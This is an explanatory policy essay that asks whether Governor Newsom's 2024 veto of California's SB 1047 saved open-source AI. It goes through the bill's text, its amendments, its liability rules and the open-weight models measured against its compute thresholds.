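# Did Newsom's veto of SB 1047 save open-source AI?

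## What was SB 1047, and who said its veto saved open source?

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill about catastrophic risks from AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Its author, Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wanted developers to test these models for the ability to cause mass harm, such as through attacks on critical infrastructure or help with biological weapons, and to put safeguards in place. The bill would have given the state's attorney general power to sue developers. Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it on September 29, 2024. Several opponents then described the veto as a win for open-source AI.

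Wiener presented the bill as a modest step. He said it was meant to write into law the safety testing that companies had already promised President Biden and other governments (CalMatters, 2024). The advocacy groups Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice sponsored the bill, which in California means they helped bring it forward and campaigned for it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited researchers in the field, supported it, as did Elon Musk, who runs an AI company. More than 125 actors, directors and other entertainment figures wrote to Newsom asking him to sign it.

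The opposition was just as mixed. Roll Call (2024) listed Google, the open-source organization Mozilla and eight Democratic members of Congress from California among the critics. One of the eight, Zoe Lofgren, had written to Newsom in August that a state AI bill offered "very little public safety benefit". Meta and OpenAI also opposed the bill, and Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, released an AI-generated rock song to urge a veto. In September, Newsom told a technology conference that the bill had "created its own weather system", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*.

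### From introduction to veto

Wiener introduced the bill on February 7, 2024, and the Senate passed it on May 21 by 32 votes to 1. On August 15, after advice from the industry, he amended it substantially. The European Audiovisual Observatory, a Council of Europe body that tracks media law, notes that he dropped a proposed new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, along with the penalty for perjury. The Assembly passed the amended bill on August 28, and the Senate approved the changes the next day. Some of the fiercest warnings about open source came before the August 15 amendments and concerned a text that never reached Newsom.

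The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 48 votes to 16, according to the official record, the California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024), which lists the ayes and noes by name. Other published counts differ. Ghaffary (2024), reporting for Bloomberg on the evening of the vote, gave 41 to 9, and Senator Scott Wiener's office gave 49 to 15 in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*.

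The discrepancies are probably innocent. Forty-one is exactly the majority a bill needs in the 80-seat Assembly, so Bloomberg's figure may well be the tally at the moment of passage, before other members added their votes. The senator's figure has the same total as the official one, 64, and a single switched or misread vote would explain the gap. (Accounts of the Senate's final vote also differ by one: the Observatory gives 30 to 9, while Senator Scott Wiener's office, in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, gives 29 to 9.)

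Seven of the 16 members listed in the Journal as voting no were Democrats, and two Republicans voted aye. Thirteen of the 77 members who had answered the morning roll call did not vote. Overriding the veto would have taken two-thirds of each house, and the Assembly's 48 ayes were six short of that.

### Open weights, open source, compute and fine-tuning

The argument about open source concerns how companies release their AI models. Each of these models is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. A company can keep the file on its own servers and sell access to the model, as OpenAI did with its leading models in 2024, or it can publish the file, as Meta did with its Llama models. Anyone can download such an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and alter it, and the company cannot recall the copies.

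Both camps usually called these models "open source", although the term strictly requires more than published weights. Open-source software comes with its source code and a licence that lets anyone use, study, change and share it for any purpose. The closest equivalent for an AI model would include the training code and a usable account of the training data, and many companies that publish weights withhold some of this. People in the debate used the term loosely. The conservative media-watch site NewsBusters even listed OpenAI among the companies offering open-source AI, in *California’s Gavin Newsom Makes SHOCK Decision on Google-Favoring AI Bill* (2024).

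SB 1047 covered models based on their cost and their training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of weights times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. A model with 100 billion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^24 operations.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data, usually at a tiny fraction of the original cost. A hospital might fine-tune a model to summarize patient notes, and someone else might fine-tune the same model so that it no longer refuses to help with weapons. The developer of a closed model can watch for this kind of misuse and cut off access, but the developer of an open-weight model can do neither. Much of the fight over SB 1047 was about who should be responsible for the harm when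 a stranger alters a published model and misuses it.

### Who claimed a victory for open source

The plainest version of the claim came from Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the online-course company Coursera. On October 2, 2024, he published a letter to his readers titled *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* (2024), which opens with "We won!" Ng wrote that open source had come "closer to taking a major blow than many people realize", and that the fight to protect it was not over. He did not explain in the letter how the bill would have harmed open source. He objected more generally that it regulated a technology when it should have regulated applications, and that it was confusing, so complying would have raised costs without making anyone safer.

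In his letter, Ng also thanked others on the winning side. They included Clément Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open models, and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had helped reach politicians. He thanked Garry Tan for organizing the startup accelerator Y Combinator against the bill. He also credited the investors Marc Andreessen, Martin Casado and Roelof Botha, as well as Yann LeCun, whom he called a powerful advocate for open research and open source.

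LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, called Newsom's decision "sensible" on X, according to VentureBeat, which also reported that many in the industry thanked the governor and said the veto could protect open-source development. Meta's public affairs manager, Jamie Radice, said in a statement to The Verge that the bill would have harmed innovation, business growth and jobs, and "broken the state's long tradition of fostering open-source development".

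Ng did not explain how SB 1047 would have hurt open source, but others offered an explanation. The newsletter From the New World, whose writer belongs to the Alliance for the Future, an advocacy group that opposed the bill, responded to the veto with a "deep dive" headed "Why Derivative Liability Hurts Open Source". It argued that a carmaker is liable when a car malfunctions and kills its driver, but not when a customer runs someone over on purpose. The newsletter said SB 1047 would have made model publishers liable for their customers' crimes, even those committed with altered versions of their models, to which someone else might have added dangerous data that the original never contained. It compared this to punishing a carmaker because a buyer mounted a machine gun on the car. How well the comparison fits depends on what the bill's final text required of the original developer.

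Lav Varshney, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, made a milder version of the same point to VentureBeat. He thought the bill's provisions on downstream uses and modifications would have made open-source innovation difficult, and he preferred that the original developers share responsibility with those who fine-tune their models. Arun Subramaniyan, chief executive of the AI startup Articul8, wrote to Legal Dive the day after the veto that companies do not want to be responsible for end uses they cannot control. He thought that making them responsible could hurt open-source development and lead to more closed systems. Both men described an incentive, and neither said the bill banned anything.

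Plenty of people welcomed the veto for reasons other than open source. Google's spokesperson thanked Newsom for helping California lead in "responsible AI tools" and did not mention open source in the statement The Verge printed. Dean Ball, a policy analyst at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, objected that the bill relied on size thresholds that were going out of date. Among those who regretted the veto, Nicole Gill of the nonprofit Accountable Tech called it "a massive giveaway to Big Tech companies". Small developers also lost something, because the bill would have set up CalCompute, a public computing cluster offering cheap access to startups and researchers, according to the response from Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*.

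### Andreessen Horowitz's campaign

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) fought the bill harder than almost anyone. It lobbied against it alongside OpenAI and trade groups for Google and Meta, Michigan Public (2024) reported in a story from NPR. After the veto, Marc Andreessen praised Newsom for siding with "California Dynamism, economic growth, and freedom to compute", which is broader than a claim about open source. "Freedom to compute" could include the freedom to publish weights, but it could equally mean the freedom to train a large closed model without filing a safety plan.

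The firm had used starker language about open source earlier. On an a16z podcast released on June 19, 2024, Anjney Midha, then a partner at the firm, warned that if the bill became law, American open-source AI research would be "completely crushed due to the legal risks involved". This wording is from NewsBusters, which quoted him after the veto. Midha spoke eight weeks before Wiener's August amendments, so his prediction does not necessarily apply to the bill that Newsom vetoed. The firm also objected to the bill in a letter dated August 2, before the amendments.

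Casado, the partner whom Ng credited with organizing "significant community efforts", looked back on the campaign that December in Brice (2024), *A16z’s Martin Casado says he doesn’t want to drive the AI regulation*. He called SB 1047 the worst of the hundreds of AI proposals then before American legislators because of the liability it placed on developers. He feared something like policing the people who write software, which would break with 30 to 40 years of policy. He also said, "I'm a venture capitalist, so clearly I've got a bias", and that he should have been one voice in the conversation but had instead been driving it.

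That bias was common among the people who celebrated. Meta published the Llama weights and had the money to train models the bill would cover. A16z had invested in Mistral, a French company that releases open-weight models, so it had both financial and principled reasons to want fewer duties for such companies. Li had argued in an op-ed that the bill would harm American innovation. Her startup, World Labs, had raised $230 million by the time of the veto, according to Fortune (2024). Newsom chose her to lead the group that would advise him on what to do next.

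None of this makes the claim wrong. Musk also had commercial interests, and he backed the bill. Mozilla's opposition is more telling because it is a nonprofit with a long record in open-source software and had no frontier model to shield from the law. This is some evidence that the worry about open source was sincere and not only a convenient argument for large companies. But Google and OpenAI, which kept their best models closed, also opposed the bill, so its defeat cannot have been a victory for open source alone.

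### How the claim hardened

None of these speakers is on record saying that the veto "saved open source". Ng came closest, with his title and his talk of protecting open source from a major blow. Meta spoke of a broken tradition, and VentureBeat reported that the veto "could" protect open-source development. "Saved" is a later summary and a stronger claim than most of the statements it summarizes, because it implies that open-weight releases would otherwise have ended or nearly ended.

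The coverage shows the claim shifting from discouragement to prohibition. CBS News reported a mild version of the critics' case, that the bill would have discouraged developers from investing in large models or sharing open-source software. NewsBusters went further on September 30, writing that the bill would likely have pushed the whole industry toward closed models like Google's and calling it "Google-favoring". That label is hard to reconcile with Google's opposition to the bill and its thanks to Newsom.

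The strongest version of the claim comes from ALEC, the American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafts model bills for conservative state legislators. After the bill failed, ALEC called SB 1047 "a functional ban on open-source AI models" and gave Meta's Llama 3 as its example. Part of ALEC's description fits an earlier draft better than the bill Newsom vetoed. ALEC wrote that developers would have to prove a model had no "hazardous capability", a term from the first versions of the bill; the final text uses "critical harm". It also mentioned criminal liability, though Wiener had removed the perjury penalty in August.

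The veto saved open source only if the final bill would have placed real duties on developers who publish weights, which can be checked by reading its text. Those duties must also have been heavy enough to stop releases that would otherwise have happened, which nobody could observe because the bill never took effect. A veto can protect open source by accident, but anyone who credits Newsom with protecting it is also making a claim about why he vetoed the bill.

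## What did the bill require of developers who publish model weights?

SB 1047 had no separate rules for open-weight models. An earlier draft defined "open-source artificial intelligence model", but the August amendments dropped the definition. In the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the phrase "open-source community" appears only in passages about a board seat and consultation. A lab that published its weights therefore had the same duties as a lab that kept them private. However, several duties covered only copies "controlled by the developer", so they reached less far for a lab that gave up control of the copies by publishing its weights.

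### Who counted as a developer

The bill would have added its main rules to California's Business and Professions Code, as sections 22602 to 22609. Under section 22602(e), a new model counted as a "covered model" only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and that computing power cost more than $100 million. The developer had to make a reasonable estimate of the cost, using average cloud prices when training began.

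Fine-tuning could also produce a covered model, if the fine-tuner started from a covered model, used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million on them. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) noted in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* that fine-tuning would apparently not have counted if the original model was below the threshold. On that reading, a lab could have trained a model with 10^25 operations and then fine-tuned it until the total passed 10^26, without the bill ever applying.

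Section 22602(i) defined a developer as whoever performs the initial training of a covered model, either from scratch or by fine-tuning above those amounts. Anyone who fine-tuned on a smaller scale had no developer's duties. Nathan Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, presented the $10 million threshold as a permanent protection for open source that no agency could change. Calvin was a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. He also wrote that the bill would now count only a person's own fine-tuning, because people who download a model may not know how much others have already done.

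The compute thresholds were less permanent, because the Government Operations Agency, a state department, would have updated them each year from 2027 with the approval of a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. Section 11547.6(c) of the Government Code would have reserved one of the nine seats for a member of the open-source community, whom the governor would appoint and the Senate confirm. The California Legislature's July 3 draft would have given the open-source community one seat out of five and set up an advisory committee to look at tax credits for developers of smaller open models. The Legislature removed both the committee and the Frontier Model Division in August.

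### Duties that stopped at the developer's own copies

The best-known duty was to be able to carry out a full shutdown. Section 22603(a)(2) required a developer to be able to stop training promptly, and to stop the covered model and every covered model derivative under its control. Section 22602(f) counted even an unmodified copy as a derivative. A copy on a stranger's computer was a derivative the developer did not control, so the developer did not have to be able to shut it down. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an unsigned guide sympathetic to the bill, says this explicitly about models whose weights a developer has released.

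Similarly, before training a model, a developer had to put reasonable cybersecurity protections in place against unauthorized access, misuse and unsafe modification of the model and any derivatives the developer controlled. Section 22603(g) gave developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general, except for incidents involving derivatives outside their control. Reportable incidents included theft and "inadvertent release" of the weights, but not deliberate publication.

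### Duties that extended to strangers' copies

Other duties had no such limit, and these were more serious for an open-weight developer. Before training began, the developer had to write a safety and security protocol, publish it with redactions and follow it. Section 22603(a)(3) required the protocol to include tests of whether the model or its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The protocol also had to explain in detail how the tests dealt with "post-training modifications", which section 22602(n) defined to include fine-tuning, adding tools or data, and removing safeguards.

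An open-weight lab would therefore have had to test both the model it released and the modified versions others could make from it. It could not have relied heavily on training the model to refuse dangerous requests. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024), committed individuals could remove the safeguards from the leading open models of the time in 45 minutes, for less than $2.50.

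Before release, Section 22603(b) required the developer to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and to keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The developer also had to take reasonable care to implement safeguards that would prevent such harm from the model and its derivatives. Finally, it had to take reasonable care to ensure that people could trace the actions of the model and its derivatives, and any resulting critical harms, to the model or derivative responsible. This last duty applied only "to the extent reasonably possible", which gave some leeway to a developer that could not see who was running its model.

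Section 22603(c) prohibited a developer from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The same prohibition applied to open and closed labs, but a closed lab that misjudged the risk could add filters or withdraw the model later. An open-weight lab had to judge the risk correctly before publishing, because it could not change or withdraw copies that others had already downloaded.

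The bill required developers to take reasonable care, not to guarantee that their models would cause no harm. Section 22606(b) listed what a court should weigh in applying that standard, including how the developer's protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models. The bill did not specify whether an open lab should be compared with other open labs or with all frontier labs. This could have mattered a good deal, since only a closed lab can monitor its users.

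Under the definition in section 22602(o)(2), a developer's safety and security protocol had to make compliance a condition of possessing the model or its derivatives. No lab can enforce that condition on people who have already downloaded them. The drafters probably had the lab's own staff in mind, because section 22603(a)(4), which required developers to ensure the protocol was carried out, mentioned only employees and contractors.

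### Exclusions and penalties

Section 22602(g)(2) removed three kinds of harm from the definition of critical harm:

- harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere;
- harm from a covered model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to what the software could do;
- harm that the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model did not cause or materially enable.

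The last exclusion is a partial answer to the carmaker comparison that From the New World made after the veto. Calvin gave the example of a criminal who makes a safe model dangerous. The developer would not be liable if the criminal could have built the dangerous model just as easily from scratch. But the exclusion did not apply if the published model gave real help, even if someone else had added the dangerous data. The developer's liability then depended on whether it had broken one of its duties, such as reasonable care. The newsletter was therefore right that the bill reached altered copies, but if it meant that a customer's crime was enough to make the publisher liable, it was mistaken.

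Only the attorney general could sue under the bill. Section 22606(a)(1) allowed civil penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and up to 30% for a later one. These penalties were available only from January 1, 2026, and only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

Brookings described this as a rule that the attorney general could sue only once a critical harm was imminent or had happened. The final text is broader. The condition applies to civil penalties and not to injunctions or damages, and the harm does not have to be a critical harm. (Calvin pointed out that California courts already grant injunctions only against acts that threaten irreparable injury, so the practical gap may have been small.)

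Section 22606(c)(1) would also have voided any contract term that shifted liability for a violation onto people in exchange for access to the developer's products. A lab therefore could not have used an open-weight licence to make downloaders pay its penalties.

### A worked example

Suppose a lab trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations for $150 million and publishes the weights. The model passes both tests, so the lab is a developer with all the duties above. After publication, the lab must still be able to shut down the copies on its own servers, but it doesn't have to be able to shut down copies on anyone else's.

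A startup downloads the model and spends $50,000 on fine-tuning. At the lab's price per operation, that buys about 7 × 10^22 operations. The startup would need a few hundred times as many to count as a developer, so it has no duties under the bill. The lab, however, should have considered this kind of fine-tuning when it tested the model before release.

A larger company fine-tunes the same weights with 4 × 10^25 operations for $30 million. This makes it the developer of a new covered model, with its own protocol, tests, audits and reports. The new model is too heavily fine-tuned to be a derivative of the lab's model, so the lab's duties over derivatives do not cover it. Section 22603(a)(3)(E) still required the lab's protocol, written before training, to address the possibility that someone would use its model to create another dangerous covered model.

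Now suppose a criminal uses the startup's version in a cyberattack that does $600 million of damage to a water system. The attorney general could sue the lab, but would have to show that the lab had violated the act, for example by never testing what fine-tuning could do. The maximum civil penalty would be 10% of $150 million, or $15 million, for a first violation and 30%, or $45 million, for a later one. Damages would be added to the penalty, and the bill did not cap them. If the lab had met its duties, the attack alone would not make it liable under the act. Other law would still apply to the criminal and the startup.

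If the company were the one at fault, its maximum penalties would be $3 million and $9 million, counting only the cost of its fine-tuning. The bill did not settle whether the $150 million the lab originally spent should count too.

### Was a cheap fine-tune a "derivative"?

The example omits an oddity in section 22602(f)(3), which defined when a fine-tuned copy counted as a covered model derivative. The section set a ceiling of 3 × 10^25 operations, above which a fine-tuned copy became a new covered model. The final text also required the fine-tuning to cost more than $10 million. Under a literal reading, the startup's $50,000 version was not a fine-tuned derivative. At the lab's prices, only fine-tuning that cost between $10 million and $22.5 million would have produced one. Nearly all fine-tuning of open-weight models costs far less than $10 million.

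The July 3 draft had no cost condition in its definition of a derivative. The August amendments added the $10 million figure to the definition of a covered model, which protects small fine-tuners. They also added it to the definition of a derivative, which oddly excludes small fine-tuners' models from that category.

Lawyers and other writers on the bill generally described the definition of a derivative without its cost condition. The law firm Pillsbury (2024) listed a fine-tuned covered model as a derivative and gave no minimum cost. The *Section-By-Section Summary* defined a derivative as any copy or modified version. Pistillo and Villalobos reproduced the cost condition in their introduction, but when discussing fine-tuning they treated any covered model retrained with fewer than 3 × 10^25 operations as a derivative.

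A court might have followed the literal words or section 7 of the bill, which called for a liberal reading in line with the act's purposes. The literal reading would have narrowed the lab's duties over derivatives, but the lab would still have had to consider cheap fine-tuning, because the duty to test for post-training modifications covered fine-tuning at any price.

### The "kill switch" dispute

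The fiercest argument about open weights was over the full shutdown requirement, whose wording changed several times during the debate. The rule on when a fine-tuned model stopped being the original developer's responsibility also changed.

| Text | What a full shutdown had to stop | When responsibility passed to the fine-tuner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 16 | The model and all its copies and derivatives, on computers in the custody, control or possession of "a person" | Never |
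| June 5 | The same, but only on computers of the original developer or a cluster operator, with an exemption for standard licences | Above 25% of the original training compute |
| June 20 and July 3 | Training, "a covered model", and derivatives the developer controls | At 3 × 10^25 operations |
| Final | Training, and covered models and derivatives the developer controls | At 3 × 10^25 operations, if the cost exceeds $10 million |

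Supporters of open models worried early on that only the developer of a closed model could carry out a full shutdown, according to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*. The California Legislature's June 5 text tried to address this by exempting models whose licence the owner neither granted at its discretion nor negotiated separately. Standard open licences meet both conditions because anyone can accept them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, thought the bill had never required developers to shut down other people's copies, and that the change made this obvious. He regretted the exemption because it meant that no one could shut down an open-weight model in an emergency. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found the exemption hard to interpret and "altogether insufficient".

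The June 20 amendments replaced that wording. In *SB 1047* (2024), its analysis for a June 18 hearing, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said that developers could build the shutdown capability into the hardware that runs a model, and that downloaded models "will not contain an immutable kill switch". But it doubted that an original developer could guarantee a model's safety after fine-tuning that used nearly a third as much compute as the original training. By the committee's figures, GPT-4 had trained on about 13 trillion tokens, and its behavior could begin to change after fine-tuning on about 200,000.

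But the new definition of a full shutdown did not quite match the committee's promise. It limited derivatives to those "controlled by a developer", but put no such limit on "a covered model". Since unmodified copies counted as derivatives, one could argue that the limit excluded copies other people had downloaded, and that "a covered model" meant only the lab's original. One could also argue that a published model is still a covered model wherever it runs, so a full shutdown would include those copies.

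This version of the bill was current on August 6, when Fei-Fei Li (2024) objected in a Fortune op-ed that the bill required a "kill switch" in every model above a certain threshold. She argued that developers would hesitate to build on programs that might later be deleted, and that the requirement would "devastate the open-source community". Gary Marcus replied in an open letter, *Dear Fei-Fei*, that as he understood the latest version, the requirement did not apply to open models once they had left the developer's control.

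In an article on misrepresentations of the bill, Brookings found the claim "more ambiguous" than the others it discussed. That seems a fair verdict on the objection at the time, because the text Li was writing about contained both the limit on derivatives and the unqualified phrase "a covered model". Her fear of deletion also had some basis, because the July draft let a court order a developer to delete a covered model that had caused harm. But she presented the harsher of two possible readings as settled, although the committee had publicly stated the milder one.

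The August amendments added "controlled by a developer" to the line about covered models and removed shutdown and deletion from the listed court remedies. *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024) reports that Wiener cited the control limit as evidence that he had listened to the open-source community. Li's objection therefore does not describe the vetoed bill, at least regarding the developer's own shutdown duty.

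The bill still provided for a narrower kind of shutdown. Section 22604(a)(6) required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down the machines on which a customer trained or ran models, with no exception for downloaded weights. The rule applied only when the customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, so it would not have affected a startup renting a few machines to run a downloaded model.

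## Would those rules have stopped open-weight releases?

The rules probably would not have stopped the open-weight releases so far. No lab is known to have published the weights of a model above the bill's compute threshold by December 2026, although several large models have no public compute estimate. The rules might have led a cautious lab to keep the weights of a later model private if it was large enough for the bill to cover and capable enough to help someone cause a critical harm.

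### Responsibility for copies no one can recall

The critics' best argument starts from the fact that a lab loses control of the copies once it publishes a model's weights. Under the final bill, the lab would still have owed reasonable care to keep altered copies from enabling a critical harm. Dean Ball, an analyst at the Mercatus Center, made this argument in *SB 1047 is Amended*, a Hyperdimensional essay on the August text. He thought the liability rules would make open-source AI "challenging, if not impossible" at the frontier, but specified that he meant future frontiers, not that of 2024.

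Ball worried most that a lab could write a good safety plan, follow it and still lose in court. Anthropic had proposed amendments that, as he read them, would have made a lab's liability depend largely on the quality of its plan, but the final bill let courts weigh other things too. Ball feared that this would amount to strict liability (liability without fault), especially for open models. He was right that even an excellent plan gave no guarantee, but reading the bill as strict liability goes too far. The attorney general had to prove a violation, and three of the four factors for judging reasonable care concerned the plan: its quality, whether the lab had followed it, and how it compared with other labs' plans.

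Ball also raised a concern about the statement that developers would have had to send the attorney general every year, assessing the risk that their safety protocols might not be enough. He said it would force open developers to state that their models were less secure than closed ones, and he expected the state to use it against them. Closed labs would have had to file the same statement, but they could have pointed to monitoring and account bans as additional safeguards.

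Ball's complaint that the bill ignored trade-offs, such as safeguards that make a model perform worse, is weaker because reasonable care normally takes the burden of a precaution into account. American courts often explain this with Judge Learned Hand's formula: skipping a precaution is careless if its burden is less than *P* × *L*, the probability of the harm it would prevent times the size of the loss. Suppose a safeguard costs a lab $2 million in lost performance. If it lowers the chance of a $500 million attack by one in a thousand, it is worth $500,000, and the lab can reasonably leave it out. If it lowers the chance by one in a hundred, it is worth $5 million, and leaving it out looks careless.

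Nobody could measure those probabilities. Zoe Lofgren and seven other California Democrats in Congress wrote on August 15 that methods for understanding and reducing AI risks were "still in their infancy", according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill*. This uncertainty affects open labs more than closed ones, since a closed lab that guesses wrong can correct its mistake.

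The same letter addressed open source directly. The members thought it unreasonable to expect developers "to completely control what end users do with their products", and thought that certifying outcomes could undermine users' privacy. The final bill required neither complete control nor certain outcomes. Kohler notes that the August amendments replaced the original "reasonable assurance" standard with "reasonable care". The privacy objection is slightly stronger, because the lab had to take reasonable care to make harms traceable to its model, and one way to do that is to watch users more closely. But the bill required this only as far as was "reasonably possible", which would probably have excused an open lab from most of it.

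Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, told Roll Call that a developer could run the proper safety tests and still be liable if someone else modified the model and caused harm. He compared this to saying that no one should produce raw materials that might go into something dangerous. This could have happened under the final text, but only if the developer had failed in some other duty, such as putting appropriate safeguards in place. Surman also feared that the bill would shut out academics and nonprofits who build on open models. Almost none of them would have had duties under the bill, given its $10 million threshold for fine-tuning. It could have hurt them only indirectly, by leaving them with fewer models to build on.

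### Did Wiener's assurances answer this?

Wiener said repeatedly that the bill accommodated open models. At a 2024 town hall described in Transformer's *Wiener*, he promised amendments to clarify that developers would not be liable for the effects of a model that someone else had "significantly" fine-tuned. He kept the promise narrowly, since responsibility passed to the fine-tuner only above the bill's high fine-tuning thresholds. Stripping the safeguards from an open model costs almost nothing by comparison, so his assurance did not cover the case his critics feared most.

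Lav Varshney suggested to VentureBeat that original developers and fine-tuners share responsibility, but the bill divided it only between a lab and a very large fine-tuner. Other laws could still have reached a smaller fine-tuner, but an attorney general looking for a defendant who could pay would probably have preferred to sue the lab.

Yoshua Bengio defended the bill on different grounds. Kohler reports that he argued open models pose risks of irreversible harm, and that a developer can't remedy those risks by forbidding illegal activity in the terms of service. His argument fits the bill's text better than Wiener's reassurance does, because if the duty of care meant anything for a dangerous open model, it had to affect the decision to publish.

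### What negligence law already required

Supporters could also reply that the duty was not new. In its analysis of the bill, the California Senate Judiciary Committee cited section 1714(a) of the Civil Code, which makes people responsible for injuries they cause through lack of ordinary care. If a lab carelessly publishes a model and someone dies as a result, the family can already try to sue.

Wiener had said something similar in a letter to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied on August 2 that existing liability for software is limited, because a contract between developer and user usually governs it and courts defer to the contract when the loss is purely economic. That point is fair for a customer whose software fails, but it doesn't apply well to a critical harm, whose victims are mostly strangers who never signed a contract and may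 have suffered physical injury.

SB 1047 would still have made lawsuits easier to win. Under ordinary negligence law, a lab could argue that it owed no duty to strangers, or that a criminal's deliberate act, rather than the release, was the legal cause of the harm. The second argument is weaker if the crime was foreseeable. The bill expressly covered harms that a model "materially enabled", and it required labs to test in advance for misuse of altered copies. A lab with records of such tests would have struggled to argue that the misuse was unforeseeable. The bill would therefore have clarified a liability that was already possible, and added penalties and a public prosecutor.

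### How much of a16z's letter survived the amendments

Andreessen Horowitz's August 2 letter is the industry's fullest legal attack on the bill, but it predates the final amendments, made later that month. The firm argued that SB 1047 favored closed models. The draft set up an advisory committee on open source, and the firm thought the committee's guidelines could only add to open developers' burdens, since the bill already set a minimum for everyone. Even nonbinding guidelines might influence what a court considered reasonable. The only benefit offered was possible tax credits, which the Legislature would have had to pass in a separate bill.

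The amendments abolished the committee, so there would have been no separate guidelines for open models. A general version of the worry remained, because all developers would have had to consider guidance from the Government Operations Agency and other standard-setters under section 22603(i). The amendments also addressed the firm's objections to criminal penalties for perjury and to a "kill switch" for copies outside the developer's control.

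The firm also wrote that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law, including startups that rely on open models. That claim is wrong under the final text. A startup that cheaply altered a copy would have made a derivative of the model, but would not have taken on a developer's duties.

The complaint that there were no standard tests for AI safety still held, and their absence left labs and auditors to work out what compliance meant. The firm was also right that the bill gave open models no special protection, apart from limiting a lab's duties over copies it didn't control.

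### A dangerous model with removable safeguards

Suppose an open-weight lab tests a covered model and finds that it gives real help with a biological weapon. Training the model to refuse such requests works well, but the lab knows that people with the weights can remove that training. A closed lab could release the model behind filters and watch for misuse. If the open-weight lab publishes the weights anyway and an attack follows, a jury could easily find that publishing was careless. The lab's test records would be the main evidence. Even without an attack, the attorney general could have asked a court to block the release.

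The lab could probably have complied only by holding back the weights, removing the dangerous knowledge thoroughly or finding safeguards that survive tampering. The critics were right that SB 1047 could have stopped an open release of this kind of model. But the same records would have been a good defense for a lab whose model showed no such ability in tests.

Ball partly accepted this. He wrote that if models became too dangerous to release openly, and a company was willing to release them anyway, a law like the amended bill would be among the lightest ways to deal with it. He didn't believe the world had reached that point in August 2024, and he wanted lawmakers to wait for evidence.

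In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. Epoch AI lists the study in *Open-weight models*. A browser attack is far less serious than $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure, but the finding makes Ball's condition seem more likely to be met than it did when he wrote.

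### Which open-weight models were big enough?

These rules would have applied only to covered models, and the open-weight models of 2024 were too small to qualify. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was the leading one that summer. Epoch AI estimates that Meta used 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train it, about 38% of the compute threshold. Training it probably cost less than the $100 million threshold too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Epoch estimates used nearly the same amount of compute, cost "a few $10M's" to train.

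Andreessen Horowitz had counted Llama 3.1 405B among at least three existing models above a threshold in the bill. The comparison was mistaken because that threshold, 3 × 10^25 operations, applied to fine-tuning a model that was already covered, whereas Meta had used that many operations to train Llama from scratch.

The firm also argued that startups routinely exceed $100 million in training costs, citing how much money they raise. But the bill counted only the cost of the computing power used to train a particular model. Epoch AI found that final training runs made up a minority of the computing budget for research and development at MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending.

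The agency could not have changed the compute threshold before 2027, so the threshold of 10^26 operations would have applied to every release in the table below. The compute estimates come from two Epoch datasets: a list from about mid-2025 of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and a table of model capabilities from August 2026.

| Open-weight model | Developer | Estimated training compute | Share of the 10^26 threshold | Epoch's confidence label |
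| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 3.8 × 10^25 | 38% | High-precision |
| Grok-2 | xAI | 3.0 × 10^25 | 30% | High-precision |
| Mistral Large 2 | Mistral | 2.1 × 10^25 | 21% | Low-precision |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 9.7 × 10^24 | 10% | Likely |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | 5.8 × 10^24 | 6% | Likely |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | 4.9 × 10^24 | 5% | Confident |
| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba | 4.8 × 10^24 | 5% | Likely |
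| GLM-4.7 | Z.ai | 4.4 × 10^24 | 4% | Likely |

None of these comes close to the threshold. DeepSeek V4 Pro would cross it only if its estimate were more than ten times too low. The estimate for Mistral Large 2 is less certain, because Epoch AI based it partly on benchmark scores. When Epoch tested that method on models with known compute, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval that ran up to 5. A fivefold underestimate would put Mistral Large 2 just over the compute threshold, though not necessarily the cost threshold.

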